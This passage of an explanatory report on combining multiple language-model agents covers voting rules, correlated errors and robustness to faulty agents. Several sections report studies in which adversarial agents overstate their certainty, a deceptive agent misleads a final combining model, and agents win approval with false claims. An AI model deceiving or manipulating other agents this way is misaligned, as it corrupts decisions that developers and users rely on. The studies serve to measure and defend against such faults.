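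Instant runoff's rankings tended to run opposite to people's, with a correlation of −0.151. Since all the other rules used the same ballots successfully, a programming error, such as reading the order of elimination backwards, seems a more likely cause than a flaw in the rule.

Low correlations are also partly a result of how the comparison is made. Chatbot Arena gives one overall ranking for each type of task, but the best model overall need not give the best answer to every question. When Gao and colleagues averaged the Kemeny rankings over a whole benchmark, the correlations were much higher, at 0.941 for school maths and 0.914 for creative writing. The second result is useful because creative writing has no answer key. But with only six models, moving one or two in the ranking can change the correlation considerably.

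For some open tasks, the outcome shows how good an answer was. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that improves machine-learning programs. At each step the agent proposed 15 changes but could run only one. Because the proposals were all different, counting votes would not help, so a judge running on the same language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. If the judge's comparisons have a Condorcet winner, it always wins the tournament.

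Picking a proposal at random gave an average score of 0.684, on a scale where 1 matches the best published results. Having the judge pick raised the average to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the judge could run small trial experiments first. Running every proposal and keeping the best one at each step would have given 0.748. The judge achieved about 40% of the possible improvement by reading the proposals, and about 70% when it could also test them.

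## What happens when the agents make the same mistakes?

The mathematical case for voting on factual questions rests on Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The theorem assumes that voters err independently, but language models' errors are usually correlated.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of agents choose between two answers. Each agent is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If *p* is above 1/2, the majority is right more often than a single agent, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below 1/2, the majority is right less often than a single agent, and its accuracy approaches zero as the group grows.

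With three agents, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

*p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) = 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>.

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five agents and 90.1% with nine. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1 − *e*<sup>−2*n*(*p* − 1/2)²</sup> for *n* agents that are each right with probability *p*. For 101 agents at 70%, that limit is 99.97%.

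Independence means that when one agent gets a question wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and always err on the same questions, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. Most groups lie between these extremes. The correlation of their errors measures where they fall, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the agents always err together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 for trading signals from language models. A majority of three signals was right 59.9% of the time, no better than one signal alone, while independent signals would have reached 64.9%.

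### Asking one model many times

For any given question, separate runs of one model are independent, because the random choices in one run don't affect the next. But every run draws from the same distribution of answers, so a vote over many runs settles on the answer the model gives most often. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* that if the correct answer is the most frequent one, the vote's accuracy on that question approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of runs grows. If a wrong answer is more frequent, adding runs drives accuracy toward zero.

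Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 70% of them it is right in 80% of its runs, and on the other 30% it is right in only 20%. A single run is therefore right 62% of the time.

| Runs | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy if every run had a 62% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| 9 | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| No limit | 70.0% | 100% |

Voting over repeated runs can gain at most 8 points here, and nine runs achieve most of that. For the same reason, although ten copies of GPT-4 beat one copy by 6.9 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this doesn't mean a thousand copies would be nearly perfect.

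Taking a majority vote across runs of the same model helps little when the runs hardly vary. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 models approved or rejected items such as computer programs and factual claims. The median correlation between runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs reduced the average loss by 0.001.

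Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that few people know exactly. Each model's repeated estimates for a question scattered independently around their average, but that average was wrong. Pooling 30 estimates therefore barely reduced the error, whereas unbiased independent estimates would have cut it by roughly 57% to 85%. Different models also tended to miss in the same direction, and averaging across them left the bias almost unchanged in three of four tests.

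A score-based rule can sometimes select a correct answer that only a minority of runs produce. Nguyen and colleagues consider a system in which a separate model grades every run. If the system adds up the grades for each answer, then with enough runs the winner is the answer with the highest product of frequency and average grade. A correct answer that appears in 40% of runs with an average grade of 0.9 beats a wrong one that appears in 60% with an average grade of 0.5, by 0.36 to 0.30. Letting the single highest-graded run decide is riskier because, if grades follow a normal distribution, the answer whose grades vary most will win with enough runs, however rarely it appears and however low its average grade.

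### How many independent votes is a group worth?

We can use the correlation of errors to convert a group's size into an effective number of votes. Record each agent's error on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose these numbers have the same variance *v* for every agent. Let *r* be the average correlation between two agents' errors. The variance of the sum over *k* agents has two parts, *kv* from the agents individually and *k*(*k* − 1)*rv* from the pairs. Dividing by *k*<sup>2</sup> gives the variance of the share of agents that err:

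(*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For *m* independent agents, this variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges with *r* = 0.391 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/*r*, or about 2.56. In a large group, even a low correlation greatly reduces the number of independent votes. Aksu points out that a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones.

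The effective number of votes matches the variance of the votes, but not necessarily their accuracy. Suppose three agents each err on half the questions, and no two agents' errors are correlated. The formula gives three effective votes, but the errors could still follow several different patterns.

| Pattern of errors | Majority is right | At least one agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents err independently | 50% | 87.5% |
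| Nobody errs on a quarter of questions; each pair errs together on another quarter | 25% | 100% |
| All err on a quarter of questions; each agent errs alone on another quarter | 75% | 75% |

A perfect judge would do best with the second pattern, in which at least one agent always has the right answer, while a vote would do best with the third. So even with three effective votes in each case, which family of rule works better can depend on how the errors overlap.

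*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the rate at which all agents are wrong at once cannot be worked out from the correlations between pairs of agents. That rate limits how accurate any vote, router or strict judge can be. In a test with 67 models, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. A developer can measure the rate directly by running the agents on questions with known answers and counting how often they all fail.

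### Nine judges and two effective votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had already answered each of these questions, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

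Kohli also simulated a panel of judges whose errors were independent of one another. The simulated judges made the same kinds of error as the real ones, at the same rates for easy, medium and hard questions. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
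| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel scored 8 to 22 points below the independent one on the first three datasets, and about 7 points below it on RewardBench. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by a margin small enough to be noise.

Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas judges who erred independently would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

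Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. With only the best judge from each family, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, less than before. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's figure to 1.94. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

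Kohli then tested other ways of combining the judges' votes. Weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers barely helped on MNLI and didn't help on the other datasets. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical errors without an answer key, closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than a plain vote on MNLI. No method that gave stable results closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

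Some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of the questions, but ambiguity can't explain most of the dependence. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. The simulation may underestimate the role of difficulty, because it treats a question as hard when people disagree about it, and a question that people find easy could be hard for every model.

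### Larger panels

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three sets of human-labelled questions. By the formula above, these panels were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. The researchers also tested how well the judges' votes reproduced the spread of human answers, which matters when the aim is to represent people who disagree. The 32 judges did this about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A panel's effective size therefore depends on its purpose, but here it was small for both.

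Newer and more varied models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

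The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%. If they had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote fell well short of that, but it still beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost 10 points more accurate than a model chosen at random. The 98.4% figure overstates what a judge picking among the models' answers could realistically achieve, because with 15 models and four options, some model will often hit the right answer by luck.

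In *SLMJury*, too, the researchers attribute the tiny gain from panels to the top judges making most of the same mistakes.

Li and Hai explain why adding agents eventually stops helping. In their model, an agent's tendency to err on a question has one component that all agents share and another of its own. A vote averages out the separate components but leaves the shared one. As the number of agents grows, the majority's error rate approaches

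Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying tendencies. This ρ is usually higher than the correlation *r* between the errors we observe. For agents that are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.6, the limit is 13.9%. That value of ρ is close to the average Li and Hai measured between open-weight models from different families. Infinitely many such agents would therefore remove less than a third of a single agent's errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives the same limit for the best possible way of combining the votes, so changing the rule would not get around it.

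### When one kind of mistake costs more

Shared errors can also change how many votes a group should require before it acts. Suppose three agents review computer programs, half of them good and half bad. Each agent approves 80% of the good programs and 30% of the bad ones. Accepting a bad program is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, so we can measure the loss as the share of good programs rejected plus four times the share of bad ones accepted.

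| Approvals required | Loss if all errors are independent | Loss if all agents approve the same bad programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.60 | 1.69 |

If all errors are independent, the group should require unanimity, which lets through only 2.7% of bad programs. If the agents all approve the same bad programs, 30% of bad programs get through no matter how many approvals the group requires. Requiring unanimity then only makes the group reject more good programs, so one approval should be enough.

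Li and Hai tested this on 174,384 votes on factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated the models' error patterns from half the items, chose thresholds for several weightings of the different kinds of error, and measured the loss on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit the weighting, but assuming the models' errors were independent, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations between errors reduced it to 50.77.

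Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing mistakes by how serious they are, which a developer can do without measuring correlations. Modelling the shared errors changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only a further 1.73. Both methods need labelled examples to estimate how often each agent approves good and bad items.

### Choosing agents that err differently

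If errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves this and gives a method for correlated errors, which starts with the most accurate model and keeps adding whichever one supplies the most new information about the correct answer. On true-or-false medical questions, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI.

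A method that only penalised similar answers, without enough regard for accuracy, worked less well. It added GPT-4.1-nano, which was right 66.8% of the time, and the combined error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Choosing well also brought only a modest gain, since GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9% and adding four models lowered it by roughly half a percentage point.

Li and colleagues started with a panel of the most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in all eight cases they examined. The judges they removed ranked in the top six, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can therefore improve a panel more than a strong one that repeats the other judges' answers. They chose the swaps using the correct answers, so a developer would need labelled data to do the same.

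Other studies also favour mixed groups. Chen found that a diverse group beats repeated runs of one model when the models are about equally accurate. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B determined the outcomes of 1,189 events from search results. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. We might expect a gain of roughly one point, because the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which makes three votes worth only about 1.3 to 1.5 independent ones.

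In Kota's study, agreement was more useful for deciding which cases needed a person. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time.

The largest reported gain comes from grading. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, cites an earlier study in which three models together graded exam scripts. They agreed with expert marks more closely than the best single model did, by up to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pooling may help more with marks than with right-or-wrong answers, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can offset each other.

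*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models had 27.9% less bias than the average single judge on one task and 18.6% less on another. Using different models helped more than using different prompts or rating scales. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from whether they compare a panel with its average member or its strongest, since a panel can easily beat the first and still lose to the second.

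### When do shared mistakes favour delegation?

Switching between ranked and score-based rules does little about shared mistakes, because both work from the same ballots. If seven of nine agents put the same wrong answer first, plurality and ranked pairs will choose it, and a sum of scores probably will too. Using weights that are optimal for independent agents can make things worse, because it counts a repeated mistake as new evidence. Three agents that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54, enough to outvote an agent that is right 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20. But if the three always give the same answer, their combined weight should be only 0.85, and the better agent should decide.

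Correlated errors therefore strengthen the case for a single decider, if the developer can identify a good one beforehand. In the Colombian test, delegating to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have gained 6.2 points over the vote, while delegating to a randomly chosen model would have lost about 10. Suppose a developer picks the best model with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other 14 at random. Delegation then beats the vote on average only if *q* is above about 64%. The developer would not need to pick the very best model, though, because each of the top four was more accurate than the vote.

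The 305 questions were enough to show that Gemini was significantly better than each of the other models, but not enough to tell the next three apart. A few hundred labelled questions may be enough to choose a decider, but they need to come from the task it will do. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI. A developer who chose it for that reason and then used it on the very similar MNLI questions would have got 68.3% right, less than the panel's 72.0%.

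Choosing the best model separately for each question is much harder. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. One trained router achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could easily be chance, and two others did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, a language model that was given each question and a description of every model's strengths, picked the same model every time.

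## Can one faulty or dominant agent decide the outcome?

Some rules let a single bad agent ruin a decision, however many sound agents take part, while others fail only if about half the agents are bad. A bad agent may have crashed, misread the question or returned unreadable output, or it may be exaggerating on purpose to sway the result. The cause doesn't affect the calculation, because the rule uses only the ballots.

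### How many bad agents does it take?

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted ballots that can push its output arbitrarily far from the truth. Suppose four agents estimate a quantity at 5, 6, 6 and 6, and a fifth reports 1,000. The mean is 204.6, and the fifth agent could push it as far as it likes, so the mean of *n* unlimited scores has a breakdown point of 1/*n*. The median, the middle number when the five are put in order, is 6 whatever the fifth agent reports. Three of the five agents would have to be faulty to move the median without limit, and its breakdown point is close to one half for large groups.

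In the opening five-agent example, using medians removes agent 5's control over the outcome. The median scores are 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins instead of C. Agent 5 can't change these medians by voting differently, because the other four agents' scores already fix them. This is useful if agent 5 is malfunctioning, but it also means agent 5 can't change the result when it has spotted an error that the others missed.

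A limited scale also restrains a bad agent, because one agent among *n* can move a mean by at most the scale's width divided by *n*. In the example, that is 10/5 = 2 points, which may still be enough to decide the outcome. The other four agents prefer A to C by 7 points in total, but agent 5 can give C up to 10 points more than A. With six other agents and the same average preference of 1.75 points, A would lead by 10.5 points among them, and agent 5 could no longer overturn the result.

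When the output is a choice rather than a number, we can ask what share of the agents would have to be bad to make a wrong answer win if they all supported it. The table assumes that all sound agents prefer the right answer.

| Rule | Share of bad agents needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed decider | One agent, if it is the decider |
| Random ballot | No threshold: a share *s* of bad agents decides with probability *s* |
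| Mean of unlimited scores | One agent |
| Mean on a scale of width *W* | *L*/(*L* + *W*), where *L* is the sound agents' average lead for the right answer |
| Borda with *m* alternatives | As little as 1/*m* |
| Median, plurality or pairwise majority | About one half |

Borda does badly when the sound agents all rank the same answer second. Each sound agent gives the right answer a one-point lead over that runner-up, but with *m* alternatives, a bad agent can take away *m* − 1 points by ranking the runner-up first and the right answer last. With ten alternatives, one bad ballot can therefore cancel nine sound ones.

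The one-half figure for voting is also a best case. Suppose there are two answers, a share *h* of the sound agents votes for the right one, and a share *b* of the whole group is bad. The right answer keeps its majority only if *h*(1 − *b*) is more than 1/2, so *b* must be below 1 − 1/(2*h*). In a large group, the limit is 37.5% if sound agents are right 80% of the time, and about 17% if they are right 60% of the time.

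### Replacing voters with random ones

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four-option questions, starting with ten working agents and replacing more and more of them with agents that voted at random. With most voting rules, accuracy held steady until about four of the ten agents were voting at random, then fell towards the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers were surprised that plurality held up well compared with the more elaborate rules. Borda's weakness, described above, may be part of the reason, since a random ballot can do more damage when the whole ranking counts.

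Random voting, however, is a mild fault. Four random voters give each of the four options about one vote on average, so six sound agents who agree would win by roughly seven votes to one. If the four bad agents all supported the same wrong answer, the margin would be six to four, and the group would get the question wrong if two of the sound agents also chose that answer.

The informed dictator was the first to collapse. Zhao and colleagues explain that the whole system fails once the dictator can't make a reasonable judgment. But a sound dictator can do better than a vote when the other agents are faulty. In their main experiment, a GPT-4 dictator that read random ballots still answered most four-option questions correctly, whereas any vote over those ballots would be right only about 25% of the time.

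### Averaging judges' scores when some judges fail

Developers often have several language models score a response and then take the mean, a method known as a panel of LLM evaluators, or PoLL. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, examine what happens when some judges fail. In their model, judge *i* fails with probability α<sub>*i*</sub>, and its scores can then be anything. Otherwise, its scores vary around the true ones. The average failure rate must be below one half, because a failing majority could imitate any result.

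Suppose every judge fails at the same rate α, and failing judges report *c* on average when the true score is *y*. The mean is then off by

α(*c* − *y*)

on average. The number of judges doesn't appear in this formula. If the true score is 3 and each judge has a 10% chance of returning a zero, the mean is too low by 0.3 on average, whether there are three judges or three hundred. If *c* has no limit, neither has the error.

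The proposed remedy, RoPoLL, keeps the judges but replaces the mean of their scores with the geometric median. Each judge scores several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its scores form a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. To find it, a program starts from the mean, weights each judge's point by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average, and repeats the weighting and averaging until the estimate settles. Judges far from the rest end up with little weight. With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

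A theorem limits the damage that failing judges can do. If all but a share α of the judges are within a distance *r* of the true scores, the geometric median is within

*r*(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of them, wherever the other judges' points lie. With one bad judge out of three, the error is at most 1.15*r*. With 40% bad judges it is at most 1.34*r*, and with 49% at most 3.6*r*. Adding judges doesn't shrink this limit, whereas the mean of sound, independent judges keeps getting more accurate as the panel grows.

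Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three datasets. In HelpSteer 2, people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. In HelpSteer 3, people rated how strongly they preferred one response to another. The reference scores in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. The researchers formed panels of three judges and replaced up to half of the individual scores with faulty ones. They measured the typical error as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.

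| Kind of fault | Error of the mean and of the geometric median |
|---|---|
| Scores far outside the scale (40% of scores, HelpSteer 2) | 4,951 for the mean, 9.2 for the geometric median |
| Each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest score (30%, HelpSteer 2) | About 1.45 and 1.18 |
| All zeros, or a mirror image of the true scores | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Small random errors around the true scores | The mean is slightly better |
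| No added faults | The geometric median's error is up to 6.4% larger, and typically 0.9% |

Taking the median of each attribute separately worked about as well as the geometric median for most faults, but less well when the fault set each attribute to a random extreme. In that test, each faulty score looks plausible by itself, but the combination is strange.

The researchers also report that a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had a lower error (1.18) than a single judge with 675 billion (1.55). The single judge had no backup when a fault replaced its scores, so this result is weak evidence about the choice of rule. The researchers accept that the fair comparison is between the two rules on the same panel, where the geometric median reduced the error by about 19%.

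Panel size helps explain why the results were so close when all the faulty scores were zeros. With three judges, the geometric median fails whenever at least two judges fail. Suppose the true score is 3, sound judges report exactly 3, and each judge independently returns a zero 30% of the time. At least two judges then fail 21.6% of the time, which puts the median off by the full 3 points. The mean is off more often but usually by less, and its root-mean-square error is 1.20, compared with 1.39 for the median. In this simplified case, the median has the smaller error only if each judge fails less than one time in six. With nine judges and the same 30% failure rate, the median is slightly better, with an error of 0.94 compared with 1.01 for the mean.

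Real judges in the study failed much less often than that. On average, the program could not read 0.6% of outputs on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, though one small model failed on a third of the HelpSteer 3 cases. At such low rates the median usually does better, but a developer could also detect unreadable output and ask the judge again. Neither remedy helps much if all the judges fail on the same responses.

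### How much would clipping the scores achieve?

The study's largest gain, from an error of 4,951 with the mean to 9.2 with the geometric median, comes from faulty scores that lie far outside a scale of 0 to 4. A simpler defence is to clip the scores, replacing anything above 4 with 4 and anything below 0 with 0. No rule could then be off by more than 4 points on any attribute. Over five attributes, the largest possible distance from the true scores is √(5 × 4<sup>2</sup>) = 8.94, so clipping alone would have kept the mean's error below 9.2.

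The geometric median is still useful after clipping, because a clipped score can still be wrong. Clipping would move most of the faulty scores to one end of the scale or the other, as in the test with random extremes. In that test, the geometric median reduced the error by about 19%, which is a more realistic estimate of its benefit for a developer who already checks that scores are valid. That check takes one line of code and should come first.

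### Coordination without a leader

So far, a trusted program has collected the ballots and applied the rule. Without one, the agents have to agree among themselves on what everyone reported, and a bad agent may send different messages to different agents. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must coordinate an attack when some of them are traitors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reviews classical results showing that a group needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* such faults, but only 2*f* + 1 if faulty members merely stop responding. For three faults, that means ten agents in the first case and seven in the second.

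*The Six Sigma Agent* treats a language model's wrong answers like the milder kind of fault and takes a majority vote among 2*f* + 1 agents. That is enough when a trusted program counts the votes, because *f* + 1 sound agents outvote *f* bad ones. But *f* must include every agent that makes an honest mistake, so that the remaining agents all give the right answer.

Many fault-tolerant systems rely on a leader that proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, points out two weaknesses. If several bad leaders follow one another, each failed proposal requires another round of slow model calls. A mediocre proposal may also pass because most voters' own answers are worse, even when some agent has a much better one.

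Jo's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Some agents write answers in parallel, and others score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria. Each evaluator sends its scores to all the others, computes the geometric median of the scores for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest result. Agents sign their messages, and the system assumes a limit on how long a message can take, so it works if most of the writers and most of the evaluators are not faulty.

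On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs was right 71 times, compared with 64 for a leader whose proposal needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needed a simple majority. However, Jo simulated the two alternatives by assuming that the leader's proposal would rank about a third or halfway down the list of answers. The result shows that the best-rated answer beats a middling one, but it isn't a comparison of DecentLLMs with an ordinary vote. Jo also assumed that bad leaders always come first, which is the worst case for delays. Delays then grew with the number of bad agents in the leader-based systems, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of that number.

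In another test, Jo took one question with eight sound evaluators and added faulty ones, which gave full marks to a faulty answer and zero to every other answer. DecentLLMs still chose a sound agent's answer with six faulty evaluators but failed with seven. Jo reports the sound evaluators' total scores, so we can work out how other rules would have done on the same ballots.

| Rule | Faulty evaluators it could tolerate beside eight sound ones |
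|---|---|
| Plurality, with tied first places shared equally | 3 |
| Mean of the total scores | 5 |
| Geometric median over five criteria (DecentLLMs) | 6 |
| Ordinary median of the total scores | 7 |
| Pairwise majority | 7 |

Plurality does worst because the sound evaluators divided their first places among several good answers, while the faulty ones all chose the same answer. The mean does nearly as well as the geometric median because the scale is limited and the sound evaluators scored the best answer far above the one the faulty evaluators chose, by 710 points in total to 181. Five more scores of 100 raise the faulty evaluators' choice only to 681. With seven faulty evaluators present, a random ballot would have picked one of them 47% of the time.

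This example covers a single question, and the faulty answer was easy to recognise because Jo created faulty answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. No sound evaluator gave it more than 39 points out of 100. An answer with a subtle error that some sound evaluators missed would have needed fewer faulty evaluators to win.

### Taking an agent's word for its own reliability

A system that weights agents by the confidence they report lets each agent set its own influence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing leaderless method that favours answers with high reported confidence. Each group of seven had four strong agents, two weak ones, and one that gave unreliable answers while claiming complete certainty.

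On 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50% after they exchanged answers this way. In Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores the others' answers itself. In each of six rounds, an agent discards up to three answers that it scores lower than its own, then revises its answer using the rest. After these rounds, the strong agents' accuracy was between 77% and 80%.

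The researchers repeated the test with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on problems from a mathematics competition. Four copies of the model worked alongside three adversarial agents. All four copies solved every problem at first. Their accuracy fell to 10% after the exchange based on reported confidence, but only to 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus. Using a stronger model does not protect the group if the rule rewards unsupported claims of certainty.

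In that last test, a simple majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents were always correct. The more elaborate protocol scored seven percentage points lower because it let the agents talk. It also needs 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls for seven agents over six rounds, compared with seven for a vote. The protocol may be worthwhile when weak agents have something to learn, but it depends on how well each agent judges answers. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own mistake.

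Another approach is to learn from experience which agents to trust. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives each agent a credibility score. After each question, the system adjusts the score according to how good the group's answer was and how much the agent contributed to it. In the main experiments, three of the five agents were adversarial. With Qwen2.5 agents on school maths problems, credibility scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5%.

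This is consistent with the limit of one half because the system also uses information that isn't on the ballots. An outside model, GPT-4o mini, grades the group's answers, and the system relies on these grades. The agents were small models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, so the grader was also more capable than they were. This method moves the single point of failure from the group to the grader.

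### Four routes to dominance

An agent that works correctly can dominate a group by using a wider range of scores than the others, as agent 5 did in the opening example. Zhao and colleagues warn that a score-based system can become autocratic if one agent's utilities dominate. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it only changes scores outside the scale and agent 5's were all within it. Rescaling, medians and ranked rules prevent it, but they also remove real differences in strength of preference.

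Many copies of one model can also dominate the outcome. If seven of ten agents run on the same model, that model decides every question on which its copies agree, even though each agent has only one vote. A fault in the model, or in a prompt that all its copies share, corrupts 70% of the ballots, and no ranked rule or median can correct for that. So a developer who relies on a breakdown point should count independent sources of failure rather than agents. One remedy is to combine each model's runs first and give each model one vote, though different models may still share mistakes.

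A chair that reads the votes and writes the final answer also has power over the outcome, and the system is only as robust as the chair, however carefully the developer chose the voting rule. An agent just before the final step can also do great harm. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) tests a mixture of agents, in which each layer of models reads the previous layer's answers and a final model combines them. Each agent had part of a passage, and the group answered questions about the whole passage. When one of the agents reporting to the final model was deceptive, removing it raised accuracy by 15% to 45%, even though the group also lost that agent's part of the passage.

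An agent with one vote can also win several more by changing other agents' minds before they vote. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates this influence from ordinary wavering by first asking agents to reconsider their answers alone. Agents who kept their answer in that test later adopted another agent's answer 29.3% of the time when they saw it without any reasons. Some of these changes corrected an error, but others introduced one or replaced one wrong answer with another.

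False claims may make an agent more persuasive. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to get another's approval. The second agent approved in 40% to 44% of the exchanges that contained a false claim and in 27% of those that didn't. This is a correlation, and its strength varied. Approval rates with and without a false claim were 48% and 16% in one setting, and 48% and 44% in another. The comparison may also understate the problem. The researchers examined 30 approvals from the second setting that were not linked to any false claim, and 24 of them rested at least partly on assertions that no available document supported.

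A bad agent doesn't always do much harm. The saboteur in Pappu and colleagues' ranking exercise did little because the other agents compromised instead of deferring. But *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites two studies in which adversarial agents lowered a group's accuracy and three in which debate amplified errors through repetition. The harm also depends on how the other agents respond. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) finds that weaker models are worse at judging other agents' arguments, and that pressure from a majority makes agents less likely to correct a mistake independently. Groups rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but doing so was the change most strongly associated with a correct final answer.

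Prompting agents to value correct answers doesn't seem to help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested prompts that promised agents a reward for correct answers. The prompts didn't significantly reduce how often agents abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one during a debate, and in many cases agents did so more often. Collecting a ballot from every agent before the discussion is a more dependable safeguard. The developer can count those ballots, or compare them with later ones to see whether the group has moved towards one agent's answer, and then check whether that agent gave any evidence for it.

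## Can an agent gain by misreporting, and do AI agents do it?

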